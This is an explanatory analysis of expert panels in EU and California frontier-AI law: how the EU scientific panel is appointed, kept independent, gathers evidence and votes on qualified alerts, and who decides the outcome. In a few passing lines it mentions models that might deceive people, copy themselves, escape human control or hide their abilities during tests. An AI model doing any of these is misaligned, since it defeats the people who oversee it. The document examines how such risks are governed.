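# Expert panels in EU and California frontier AI law: their powers and who has the final say

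## The laws, the institutions and the meaning of final say

Some laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, give a body of outside experts a formal role in overseeing developers. The European Union has such a body, the scientific panel, under Article 68 of its AI Act. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but the governor vetoed it. The state's later law, SB 53, has no expert body.

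All three designs have to deal with disputes in which outside experts think a model is dangerous and its developer, having run its own tests, disagrees. The harm that worries the experts has not happened, so neither side can use it to settle the argument, and the model may already be on the market. The statute, or a gap in it, determines whose judgement counts: the experts', the developer's, a public authority's or a court's. Usually several of them are involved, in a fixed order, each with power over a different part of the question.

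### The models that the EU rules cover

The AI Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained network itself, and a system, which is a product built around it, such as a chatbot. The *Article 51* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, an annotated web version of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker brings it to market, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

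Some of these models are also labelled "with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. RGPD's *Article 51* lists two ways a model can get the label. Either it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission may decide this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a reasoned notice that the scientific panel adopts by majority vote.

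Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the total computation used to train it passes 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. A cluster that sustained a billion billion such operations every second would need about 116 days to reach that total. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidance by the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a developer may contest the presumption by trying to show, from what the model can actually do, that it presents no systemic risk.

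Experts and a developer can disagree about whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class and whether it poses a concrete danger. The panel can send an alert about either. Classification matters because it brings duties. The provider (the Act's word for the developer that places the model on the market) must assess and mitigate the model's risks, report serious incidents and take cybersecurity measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

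### The Commission, its AI Office and the AI Board

The Act assigns much of the work on these models to the AI Office, which is legally part of the Commission. Article 3(47), as reproduced by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and requires references to the Office to be read as references to the Commission. A developer or expert who dislikes a decision of the Office therefore cannot appeal to the Commission, because the Commission made the decision. Under Article 68, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission also selects the members of the scientific panel and receives their alerts.

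People who want something from the AI Office seem to understand this. When researchers and civil-society groups called for firm use of the new enforcement powers in the summer of 2026, they addressed Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Few staff do the daily work. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

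The AI Board, which is unrelated to California's Board of Frontier Models, is made up of representatives of the EU's member states. The Commission must inform the AI Board before it uses its powers in response to an alert, and the AI Office must keep the Board informed of the measures that follow. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 90* does not require the Board's consent. The Board has more influence elsewhere in the Act. When the Commission assesses whether an industry code of practice covers the duties of model providers, it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, although the Board has no veto.

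### California's chain

California divides the same functions among more institutions. The legislature passes a bill and the governor signs or vetoes it. State agencies then gather information and prepare advice. The Attorney General, whom voters elect separately from the governor, enforces the law, and courts decide whether a company has broken it.

Under SB 53, one California office receives incident reports and another can act against the developer, whereas in the EU the Commission does both. According to the Governor of California's official announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of potential critical safety incidents from companies and the public. The Attorney General's office enforces a civil penalty for noncompliance, and the California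 Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year.

Experts advised on the design of California's law but had no standing role in judging particular models under it. At Governor Gavin Newsom's request, a group of academics and other specialists wrote a report on how the state should regulate frontier models, and the announcement presents SB 53 as a response to the report's recommendations.

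### Where each law stands

EU legislators adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and its provisions took effect in stages. The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. During the year in between, as Soares noted, the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines. It appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If the panel had issued an alert before 2 August, the Commission could not have used enforcement powers in response.

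The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information fairly soon afterwards, on 29 August 2026. These are demands under Article 91 that a developer supply documents or answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, an article on a legal news site, describes two sets of requests. One set concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations of models, and went to companies that the Commission did not publicly name. The other concerned copyright and summaries of training data, and went to more than 30 companies.

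California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it that September, so no developer ever owed a duty under it and nobody ever sat on the Board of Frontier Models. The bill's complete text shows what the Board could have done, but not how it would have behaved. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

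The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act in 2026, did not change the articles on the scientific panel or on the Commission's powers over models. It came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's note, calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) lists each amended article in order. The list does not include Article 68, which establishes the panel, or Articles 90 to 94, which contain the qualified alert and the powers that may follow it; the entry after Article 77 is Article 95. The European Commission's *Article 93*, which follows the consolidated Act as at 27 July 2026, shows no mark of amendment either.

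The best-known part of the Omnibus delays the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. The legislators did not change the start date for duties on general-purpose models, which is in a separate point of Article 113.

Some changes relate to the panel's work. A new paragraph in Article 64 requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the sum to the annual budget. A revised Article 69 ties the fees that member states may have to pay for experts' help to the rates the Commission pays.

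The larger change is that the AI Office now has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over those in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it may inspect premises, impose fines and appoint independent outside experts and auditors. The AI Office can therefore enforce two sets of rules against a company that sells a chatbot running on its own model, one for the model and one for the product. Article 90 links an alert only to the powers in its own section of the Act, which deals with models. The new powers over systems are in a different section, and the Omnibus did not give the panel a matching alert about systems.

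### Four powers an expert body may hold

An expert body may hold any of four powers, which differ considerably in strength, so it is vague to say only that experts "oversee" AI.

A panel may have the power to advise, in which case the recipient considers the advice and then decides for itself. The European Commission's official page for the EU panel, *AI Scientific Panel*, calls it an "expert advisory body", and its work so far fits that description. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that in autumn 2026 the panel contributed questions to requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Such advice can matter a lot, because a company must answer an outside scientist's question once it is part of a request, but it was the AI Office that made the requests.

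It may compel a response. The recipient can still refuse, but must do so openly, normally with reasons and by a certain date. Under the Omnibus, for example, a national market surveillance authority, a body that polices products on sale, may send the AI Office a reasoned request if it has good grounds to suspect a breach involving an AI system under the Office's exclusive competence. The AI Office then has at most four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not.

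Article 90 contains no equivalent for the scientific panel. After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, but the article sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to explain inaction. *Recital 163* in the Act's preamble, as published by Mishcon de Reya, suggests that alerts do lead to action, since it refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". A recital explains a law's purpose and cannot create a duty by itself, so "may" is probably the safer guide, although a separate implementing regulation adds procedure to the article.

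An expert body may also have the power to approve rules, meaning that a general standard cannot take effect without its consent. Such a rule might set the amount of training computation above which the law covers a model. It binds every developer in its scope rather than a particular one. SB 1047 would have given the Board of Frontier Models this kind of power.

Finally, a body may decide that a model's developer must fix the model, limit its availability or take it off the market. Under Article 93, the Commission may request such measures, up to withdrawal or recall. No expert body holds this power in any of the three designs.

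A body that holds one of the four powers may lack the others, even weaker ones. For example, a board that can block a new threshold may be unable to make anyone examine a particular model, and a panel that can issue a warning about a model may have no vote on the rules that govern it.

### Three questions inside "final say"

Final say, as the term applies to these laws, is the power to settle a question so that no other body in the same design can reopen it, courts apart. The exception for courts is there for a practical reason. Judges can review public decisions in both the EU and California, and if they counted, the answer would nearly always be "the courts", which would hide everything that happens before a case reaches them. Even without the courts, the phrase runs together decisions that may lie with different people. Three questions separate them:

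1. Who decides whether anyone examines the concern?
2. Who decides what the developer must do?
3. Who can overturn that decision?

In the EU, the scientific panel can raise a concern with the Commission, but the Commission answers the first two questions, and the third goes to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Under SB 53, Cal OES may receive a report about a dangerous incident, the Attorney General chooses whether to seek a penalty, and a court rules on the claim. Outside experts do not decide any of the three questions in either place.

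The order of the questions matters because a "no" to the first, whether to examine the model, usually means that nobody reaches the others. A developer can contest an order it receives, but experts whose warning leads to no examination have no finding to dispute and no measure to call too weak, and nothing changes for the model. For someone who believes that a model is dangerous, the power to decline to examine it may well be the most important one in the design, and it leaves the least record.

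## Appointing the EU scientific panel and keeping it independent

The Commission selects the scientific panel's members, but Article 68 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone when doing panel work. Articles 3 to 13 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set out the detailed rules. These give members some independence from AI developers but much less from the Commission, which assigns the panel's work, pays for it and staffs its office.

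### The call and the first appointments

Article 3 requires the Commission to recruit panel members through an open call. For each two-year term, the Commission sets the number of seats, up to 60, after consulting the AI Board. It chose 60 for the first term. Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025).

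The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These areas include testing what models can do, measuring the computation used in training, protecting a developer's systems against theft, and studying how a model might deceive people, copy itself or escape human control.

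More than 1,000 people applied, according to *CISPA researcher Mario Fritz appointed to Scientific Panel of EU AI Office* (Michely, 2026), so the Commission appointed fewer than one in sixteen applicants. Qualified applicants who were not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace a member who leaves.

Most of the 60 people appointed in June 2026 work at universities, and the rest work for public-sector bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups, according to the European Commission's list of members. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Industry representatives sit on a separate body, the Advisory Forum, whose appointment the Commission announced at the same time.

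Under Article 5, the members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them. The article does not expressly require the Commission to accept the members' choice. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish professor at Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. The Commission must consult the chair before it assigns tasks, and the chair can ask for a public-record hearing with outside parties if at least three members want one.

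### The dispute over national quotas

Article 3 also limits the Commission's choice by nationality. The panel must include between one and three nationals of each EU member state and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to both the European Free Trade Association and the European Economic Area. The minimum holds only if a suitable person applies and the panel can still cover the necessary fields. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, which is 48 of 60.

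Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, objected to the quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), before the Commission chose the panel. By his account, member states had pressed for the quotas and had leverage because the Commission needed their approval for the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone ready to work on the most advanced models, since the field was still young. He argued that earlier EU expert groups had relied on generalists, with mixed results. He wanted the Commission to use the exceptions in Article 3 to recruit specialists, especially people outside the AI companies who had tested models, and to include members in their twenties and thirties.

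In the regulation's preamble, the Commission offers little justification for the quotas beyond fair geographical representation, which artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists among the panel's selection requirements. A more practical argument is that the panel assists national market surveillance authorities as well as the AI Office, and an authority in a small country may get more use out of a panel that includes somebody who knows its institutions. The preamble describes this assistance as a way to strengthen national capacity.

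The published list allows a check of each rule against the result:

| Rule in Article 3 | Panel appointed in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least one national of each EU state | All 27 states have a member |
| At least one national of each EEA-EFTA state | Iceland and Norway have one each, Liechtenstein none |
| At most three nationals of each of these states | Seven states have three: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden |
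| At least 48 of 60 from these states | 49 |

The one-per-country rule narrowed the field less than Zenner feared, because it applies to nationality rather than place of work. The only Irish member works in Britain, and so does the only Greek one, Haralambos Mouratidis, according to the University of Essex's *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. One of Lithuania's two members, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which announced his appointment and called the panel an independent body (CAIS, 2026). Small countries could therefore draw on researchers who had left, which answers much of Zenner's objection. But this also weakens the practical argument for quotas, since someone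 who has made a career abroad may have no special knowledge of the regulator at home.

The four-fifths rule probably had more effect. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 seats open to other nationalities, with two members each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. (Zenner counted Switzerland towards the four-fifths, but it is outside the EEA.) Much work on testing frontier models takes place in the United States and Britain, so a panel chosen on expertise alone might well have had more members from those countries. Outsiders can't properly check this, because the Commission must publish the names of the members but not those on the reserve list.

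National quotas also do not spread members across institutions. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel includes three current and two former members of a single research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, says ten of its members are on the panel.

### Independence from developers

Article 10 requires that an expert be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider" during the term of office, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". It is not quite clear whether the last clause applies to employment as well as contracts. The more natural reading is that it applies only to contracts, so any employment with a provider is barred, but a contract is barred only if it could sway the expert. The grammar would also let an expert argue that a particular job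 was harmless. The conflict-of-interest rules were a sensitive part of the regulation, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported that the Commission had significantly changed them after an earlier draft.

The call for applications has no such clause and rules out any contractual relationship with a provider from the date of application onwards. Taken literally, this would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, so the rule needs some qualification. But someone then has to judge which contracts matter, and Article 10 gives no examples.

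The ban also covers only the expert's own contracts. This matters for people who test models for a living, because their organisations often need a developer's cooperation to see a model before its release. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the German members, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model for deceptive behaviour before its release in 2024. If a developer makes an agreement with an organisation, the organisation's staff have no contract with the developer themselves, so on a literal reading the ban does not apply to them, although the distinction means little for someone who runs the organisation.

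Article 10 also does not cover past jobs. Miles Brundage, one of the American members, worked at OpenAI until 2024, but the test applies to the term of office, which began in 2026. Nothing in Articles 3 to 13 stops a member from joining a developer after the term ends, although the duty of confidentiality continues.

The Commission relies on disclosure to identify interests that the ban does not cover. On its form, applicants declare jobs, advisory posts and research support from the previous five years, including support that went to their research institution. Work at Apollo or OpenAI during that period would have to be declared. Applicants also declare shareholdings above €10,000 in any one relevant company, patents that the panel's work might affect, and the interests of close family members. The Commission publishes the forms of everyone it appoints, but takes technical steps to keep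 them out of search engine results.

Commission staff review applicants' declared interests and decide whether any amount to a conflict. If they find one, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as keeping them out of certain meetings or requiring them to abstain from a vote. Since an alert needs a majority of the panel's members, an abstention would probably have the same effect as a vote against.

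The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued in a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, that managing conflicts in this way cannot work. It said that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics, and that the only remedy was to appoint nobody with a conflict. Zenner, by contrast, thought that ties to industry need not be a problem if a decent number of members had none and the panel was impartial as a group.

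ICCL and Zenner disagree partly about how many good candidates have no ties. ICCL expected the Commission to find such candidates easily, because it and the member states fund so many leading academics. Zenner thought the best people often had some connection, through research grants, testing contracts or policy work. More than 1,000 people applied, so ICCL may well be right about AI expertise in general. Its view is harder to believe for people who have tested unreleased models, because developers control access to those models.

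ICCL's legal warning holds either way. ICCL cited *D&A Pharma*, a March 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, as a recent example of a successful challenge over experts' impartiality. A developer that receives an unwelcome order from the Commission could search panel members' public declarations for ties to a competitor.

### A member who also advises the AI Office

Article 10 covers independence from providers. It does not cover members who work for the Commission, although one panel member appears to do so.

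Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies the verification and control of automated systems, is one of the panel's three Italians. Around the start of enforcement in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* named him as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, and the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* confirmed the appointment. The Commission's list of panel members still included him when it updated the page on 5 November. He therefore appears to hold both roles, though the list may be out of date.

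The European Commission's organisation chart shows that the second role is a post within the Office. According to the job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser leads the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI and focuses on testing and evaluating models, working closely with the safety unit. Abate could therefore vote for an alert as a panel member and then advise the Office, which decides what to do about it.

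The closest rule, in Article 7, covers members whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission must consider whether the evaluation could compromise a task that the member already has on the panel, and if so it gives that task to someone else. The Commission could handle Abate's position similarly by keeping him off panel work that he would later assess for the AI Office, but nothing in Articles 3 to 13 specifically requires this. One vote in 60 will rarely matter. Ten AI Office advisers on the panel would matter much more, and no rule in those articles expressly prevents that either.

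### The Commission's hold on staff, tasks and pay

The panel has no staff of its own. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, both part of the Commission, jointly run its Secretariat. The Secretariat identifies and manages members' conflicts of interest, checks that members follow the rules of procedure, and processes national authorities' requests for help. It also proposes the rules of procedure, which members adopt by majority vote but only with the Secretariat's agreement, so the panel cannot change its rules without the consent of Commission staff.

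Under Article 7, the Commission also assigns members to each task after consulting the chair, and it may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work with two contributors. It considers expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. Members can express interest in a task but have no right to it, and the regulation does not require the Commission to explain why it did not choose a member. According to the Commission, the AI Office presented its priorities at the panel's November 2026 meeting and invited members to suggest topics.

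As an exception, Article 7 allows members to prepare a qualified alert or take up other panel work on their own initiative at any time. The Commission cannot prevent them from starting by declining to assign the task.

The Commission could remove a member, but the regulation allows this only for a breach of the rules on independence or confidentiality, not for disagreeing with the Commission. The call for applications adds a looser ground, under which the Commission may dismiss members "no longer capable of contributing effectively to the group's deliberations". The Commission would decide whether a member meets that description, and the other members have no vote. If the Commission wanted to be rid of a troublesome expert, it might simply wait for the member's two-year term to end, because the regulation contains no criteria for renewal. The first members' terms end in mid-2028.

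Under Article 9, the Commission pays panel members only for work as a rapporteur or contributor on tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are therefore unpaid, as are those who read the draft and vote on it. The Commission reimburses travel for panel activities within the available budget.

The restriction is sensible because without it members could create paid work for themselves. But alerts are the work the AI Office is least likely to request, and a well-documented one could take weeks. Members whose employers let them spend time on alerts can do this work more easily than independent researchers can. Some of the employers most willing to allow this may be AI safety organisations, which have their own views on how dangerous these models are.

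## How the EU panel gathers evidence and adopts a qualified alert

Under Article 90(1) of the AI Act, the scientific panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. Members who prepare an alert, which is unpaid work, must first decide which ground they are alleging.

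### What the panel has to suspect

An alert about a model's danger must concern a risk that is concrete and identifiable, terms that Article 90 does not define. These terms probably rule out a general worry that models are becoming too capable. Panel members would have to explain how the particular model could lead to harm, for example by helping people with little training break into the control systems of power stations. The harm would also have to matter to the Union as a whole, though it need not have happened yet. Such an alert can concern any general-purpose model, including one outside the systemic-risk class.

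An alert about classification does not have to explain how harm would occur. The easiest case is a model whose training appears to have used more than 10^25 operations, because the Act then presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Panel members could estimate the total from public information about the developer's chips and how long it ran them.

A smaller model that performs as well as the largest ones is a harder case. Unless tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, it joins the class only if the Commission decides that it is equivalent, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include the size of the dataset, the number of registered end users and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network). Taken literally, this makes the ground for an alert circular, because the model doesn't meet the condition until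 the Commission decides, and the alert is supposed to come before that decision. Presumably the panel only has to suspect that the model is equivalent, since otherwise it could never use this ground for the models where it is most needed.

Article 52(4), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lets the Commission designate a model as presenting systemic risks after an alert under "Article 90(1), point (a)", the ground about danger. This looks like a drafting mistake, since one would expect a reference to the ground about classification as well. The omission should matter little because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, but a careful panel would rely on both grounds whenever the facts allowed it.

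"Reason to suspect" is a low bar under either ground. The panel doesn't have to show that a model is more likely dangerous than safe, so a member who thinks it is probably safe can vote for an alert without contradiction. One worrying test result could be enough if members can explain why it matters. The low bar suits the purpose of an alert, because Article 90 lets the Commission then use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", and that assessment can provide stronger evidence.

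### Starting work and finding evidence

Article 7 of the European Commission's implementing regulation sets no minimum number of panel members for starting an alert on their own initiative, so two members could begin one. They do not have to tell the developer or the AI Office. Unless they want the Commission's help, the first formal obstacle is the panel's vote.

Much of the information that panel members need may be public. They can read research papers and developers' safety reports, and they can test released models themselves. Article 90 expressly allows an alert to include information that the panel has gathered on its own initiative. These methods work best for behaviour that anyone with access to the model can reproduce, and much less well for versions that a developer uses only internally or for unpublished test results. Some members may know about these from their other work, but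 a confidentiality agreement with the developer would often stop them from using that knowledge in an alert.

The AI Office has other sources. Before enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission launched a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The implementing regulation gives the panel no right to see the reports these channels receive, so members drafting an alert could be unaware of the best evidence for it even when the AI Office has that evidence.

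Article 7 expressly allows the panel to gather evidence for alerts through hearings, but they are a fairly weak tool for this purpose. Three members can request a hearing, but the chair doesn't have to act on the request. Article 7 also describes hearings as "thematic", which suits a general topic, such as models that hide their abilities during tests, better than an inquiry into one company's product. Nobody has to attend or answer questions. The Commission must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions, so an employee with bad news about their own company would be unlikely to share it at a hearing.

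The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, responded to a draft of the regulation in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024). It said the panel should have to consult civil society, academics and industry when preparing an alert, because a narrow group could miss ways in which models and risks interact. The final regulation leaves consultation optional. This is probably the better rule for alerts, since compulsory consultation would take time and give the developer an early opportunity to lobby panel members before they vote.

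### Asking for a developer's documents

The panel can ask the Commission to send a developer a request for information and share the reply, but cannot itself order the developer to hand over anything. Articles 15 to 17 of the implementing regulation set out the procedure for these requests for assistance.

Only the rapporteur for a task may submit the request, and at least one-third of the panel's members (20 of 60) must first authorise it. They need to agree only that the rapporteur should make the request, not that the model is dangerous.

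The request must name the rapporteur and any contributors and state what they want the information for. It must also show that the information is necessary, meaning that a refusal "will prevent" the rapporteur from carrying out the task. Finally, it must show that the request is proportionate, meaning that the amount, scope, detail and type of material do not go beyond what the task needs. A rapporteur who wants the results of one set of cyber-attack tests on one model has a much better case than one who wants every safety record the company has.

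The panel may find it hard to show that it needs documents to send an alert. An alert requires only reason to suspect, so the AI Office could reply that members who already have grounds for suspicion can send one without the documents. Members without such grounds would seem to be requesting documents in the hope of finding some. The panel's best answer is probably that an alert must also describe the relevant facts and give proper reasons, and that the documents might show the suspicion to be wrong. An unjustified alert takes up the developer's and the AI Office's time, so both have some interest in letting the panel check first. Still, the low standard for alerts gives the AI Office a reasonable argument for refusing the data.

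The AI Office has two weeks to process the request from the day it receives a complete version. It can ask the rapporteur for further information at any time before it decides, and the request does not count as complete until the rapporteur supplies that information. A question on the thirteenth day could therefore postpone the deadline until two weeks after the answer. Article 16 does not limit how often the AI Office may do this.

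If the AI Office finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must notify the panel and give its reasons. The panel can therefore compel a response, which it cannot do in most of its work. If the AI Office finds the request justified, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission but does not have to. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the parent provision, the Commission likewise "may" send the request for information. The implementing regulation is firmer about requests from national market surveillance authorities. When one of them asks for the panel's help and the AI Office considers the request necessary and proportionate, the Commission "shall" appoint a rapporteur and two contributors.

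The AI Office could therefore accept that the panel needs the information and then do nothing, with no express duty to explain why. The preamble implies that it would act, since it describes the AI Office as preparing a request for information once it has decided to honour the panel's request. The AI Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests and its decisions about them, so member states should notice if it keeps refusing. But these reports do not have to be public, and the regulation gives the panel no right of appeal.

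A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must supply the information, but the Commission chooses the deadline, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The two-week limit covers only the AI Office's processing of the panel's request. Neither law limits the total time between the panel's request and a member reading the reply, and the developer may still be selling the model during that time.

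Article 91 also contains an incorrect cross-reference, which a developer's lawyers might try to use. It allows these requests for the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph covers the selection of experts, and the tasks are in Article 68(3). The implementing regulation refers to the correct paragraph. A court would probably treat the wrong number as a drafting error, because this part of Article 91 would otherwise have no purpose.

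Once the developer's documents arrive, the rapporteur must promise to use them only for the stated purpose and describe the measures for keeping them confidential. The AI Office then has a second chance to refuse access, if it sees a foreseeable risk to security or confidentiality. If it grants access, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the documents, for a limited time that they can ask to extend. The Future of Life Institute had suggested access for as long as the task required plus 30 days, but the final text specifies no period.

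### When members start the alert themselves

A request for assistance requires a rapporteur, and the regulation contains three different rules about who appoints one. Under Article 7, the Commission may appoint the rapporteur in consultation with the chair. Article 15 refers to a rapporteur whom the Secretariat has appointed. In the preamble, the chair and the Secretariat make the appointment together. Commission staff run the Secretariat, so they are involved in all three versions.

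This creates a difficulty for members who start an alert on their own initiative. They can choose someone to lead the drafting, but that choice does not make the person a rapporteur under Article 15. Without an appointed rapporteur, nobody can submit the request for assistance, even if 40 members would authorise it. The regulation does not clearly require anyone to appoint a rapporteur for such an alert. It also does not require anyone to give reasons for leaving the post empty, whereas the AI Office must explain why it has rejected a request.

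The Secretariat may well routinely appoint whoever is leading the work. If 20 members wanted information about a model and the Secretariat prevented them from asking for it, the chair could object, and the Commission would have to explain the decision to the panel it had recruited. The preamble also describes these requests as a way to empower the panel to perform its tasks effectively, and those tasks include alerting the AI Office. These are reasons to appoint a rapporteur when members need one. But members would be depending on the good sense of the Commission's staff when the members may be about to tell the Commission that it has missed something.

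The restriction on access also causes a problem when the panel votes, because most members may not have seen the developer's documents. If the Commission appoints a rapporteur and the usual two contributors, only those three members of a full panel of 60 can read them. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 must come from members without access.

The regulation does not specify how much the three may tell the other panel members. Every member has a duty of confidentiality, so a short summary within the panel might be acceptable, but a detailed one could amount to giving colleagues the access that Article 17 denies them. A rapporteur could include "informing the panel's vote" in the purpose of the original request, since the promise about use refers back to that purpose. It is unclear whether the AI Office would accept this.

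Limiting access is reasonable because a developer's safety documents may describe how to get around its safeguards or how it trains its models, and a leak is more likely with 60 readers than with three. Still, the members sign confidentiality declarations before they start work, and the Commission could have offered them a secure place to read key documents before voting. Under the present rules, they may have to trust three colleagues, which is awkward in a disputed case because those three might disagree about what the documents mean.

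For these reasons, members in a hurry may do better to send an alert based on public evidence and let the AI Office obtain the developer's documents afterwards. However, the panel would then have to decide whether to send the alert without seeing those documents, and the Commission would decide what they meant.

### The vote

Article 18 requires "at least a simple majority of the members" for an alert. This most naturally means a majority of all members, including those who do not vote. With 60 members, the panel needs 31 votes in favour. If one member had resigned and not been replaced, 30 votes from the remaining 59 would be enough.

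Absences therefore make an alert harder to adopt. If 40 members voted, more than three-quarters would have to support it, and if only 30 voted, it could not pass even unanimously. Low turnout is a real possibility because the members have other jobs and many will be voting on a subject outside their field.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission's draft of the regulation set an even higher bar by requiring a qualified majority, meaning more than a bare majority. The institute argued that this made little sense for a notice that does not automatically lead the Commission to designate a model, and that it would cause delay and deadlock. If the qualified majority had been two-thirds, for example, an alert would have needed 40 votes, and 21 members could have blocked one by staying away.

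The final text sets the threshold at a simple majority, but the words "at least" may leave slight room for a higher one. Article 18 also allows the panel to introduce "more specific procedures" in its rules of procedure. These are probably things like notice periods and ballots, since the Commission would probably have mentioned a power to change the majority if it had meant to give one. Someone could still argue that the panel may use its rules to raise the threshold.

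The panel must have rules of procedure that cover voting, "including through silence procedure". In a silence procedure, a circulated text passes unless enough people object by a deadline. If the panel voted on an alert this way, members who didn't reply would in effect vote for it, whereas not voting at a meeting would in effect be a vote against it.

Suppose that 20 members approve a draft alert, 10 object and 30 never reply. The draft fails in an ordinary vote, because it is 11 votes short, but passes in a silence procedure that only objections from a majority can stop. If a single objection were enough to stop a text, any member could block the alert, or at least force the panel to hold an ordinary vote.

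The European Commission let an earlier expert group on AI adopt opinions by written procedure. The procedure ended without a result if a simple majority of the group asked to discuss the question at a meeting. If the same rule applied to the scientific panel, it would have to meet about a draft only if at least 31 members asked.

It is not clear which version the panel uses, or whether it has adopted its rules yet. Article 8 requires the rules to be published on a Commission website. The Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, links to the members' declarations but does not mention any rules of procedure. The panel first met more than three months before that update.

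Even if the rules allow a silence procedure, the panel would be unwise to use it for alerts. Article 18 requires a "decision" by a majority of members, and a developer could argue that 30 members who did not reply had not made one. A recorded vote would be slower but much harder to challenge. Silence procedures are better suited to routine documents.

### Members who lose the vote

Members who lose the vote cannot send a minority alert, because Article 90 of the AI Act gives the power to the panel and Article 18 of the implementing regulation requires a majority for every alert. Article 68(5) of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to make arrangements for the panel "and its members" to issue alerts, and the first article of the implementing regulation repeats those words. This wording suggests that a minority alert might be possible, but it may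 mean only that individual members can prepare an alert for the others to adopt.

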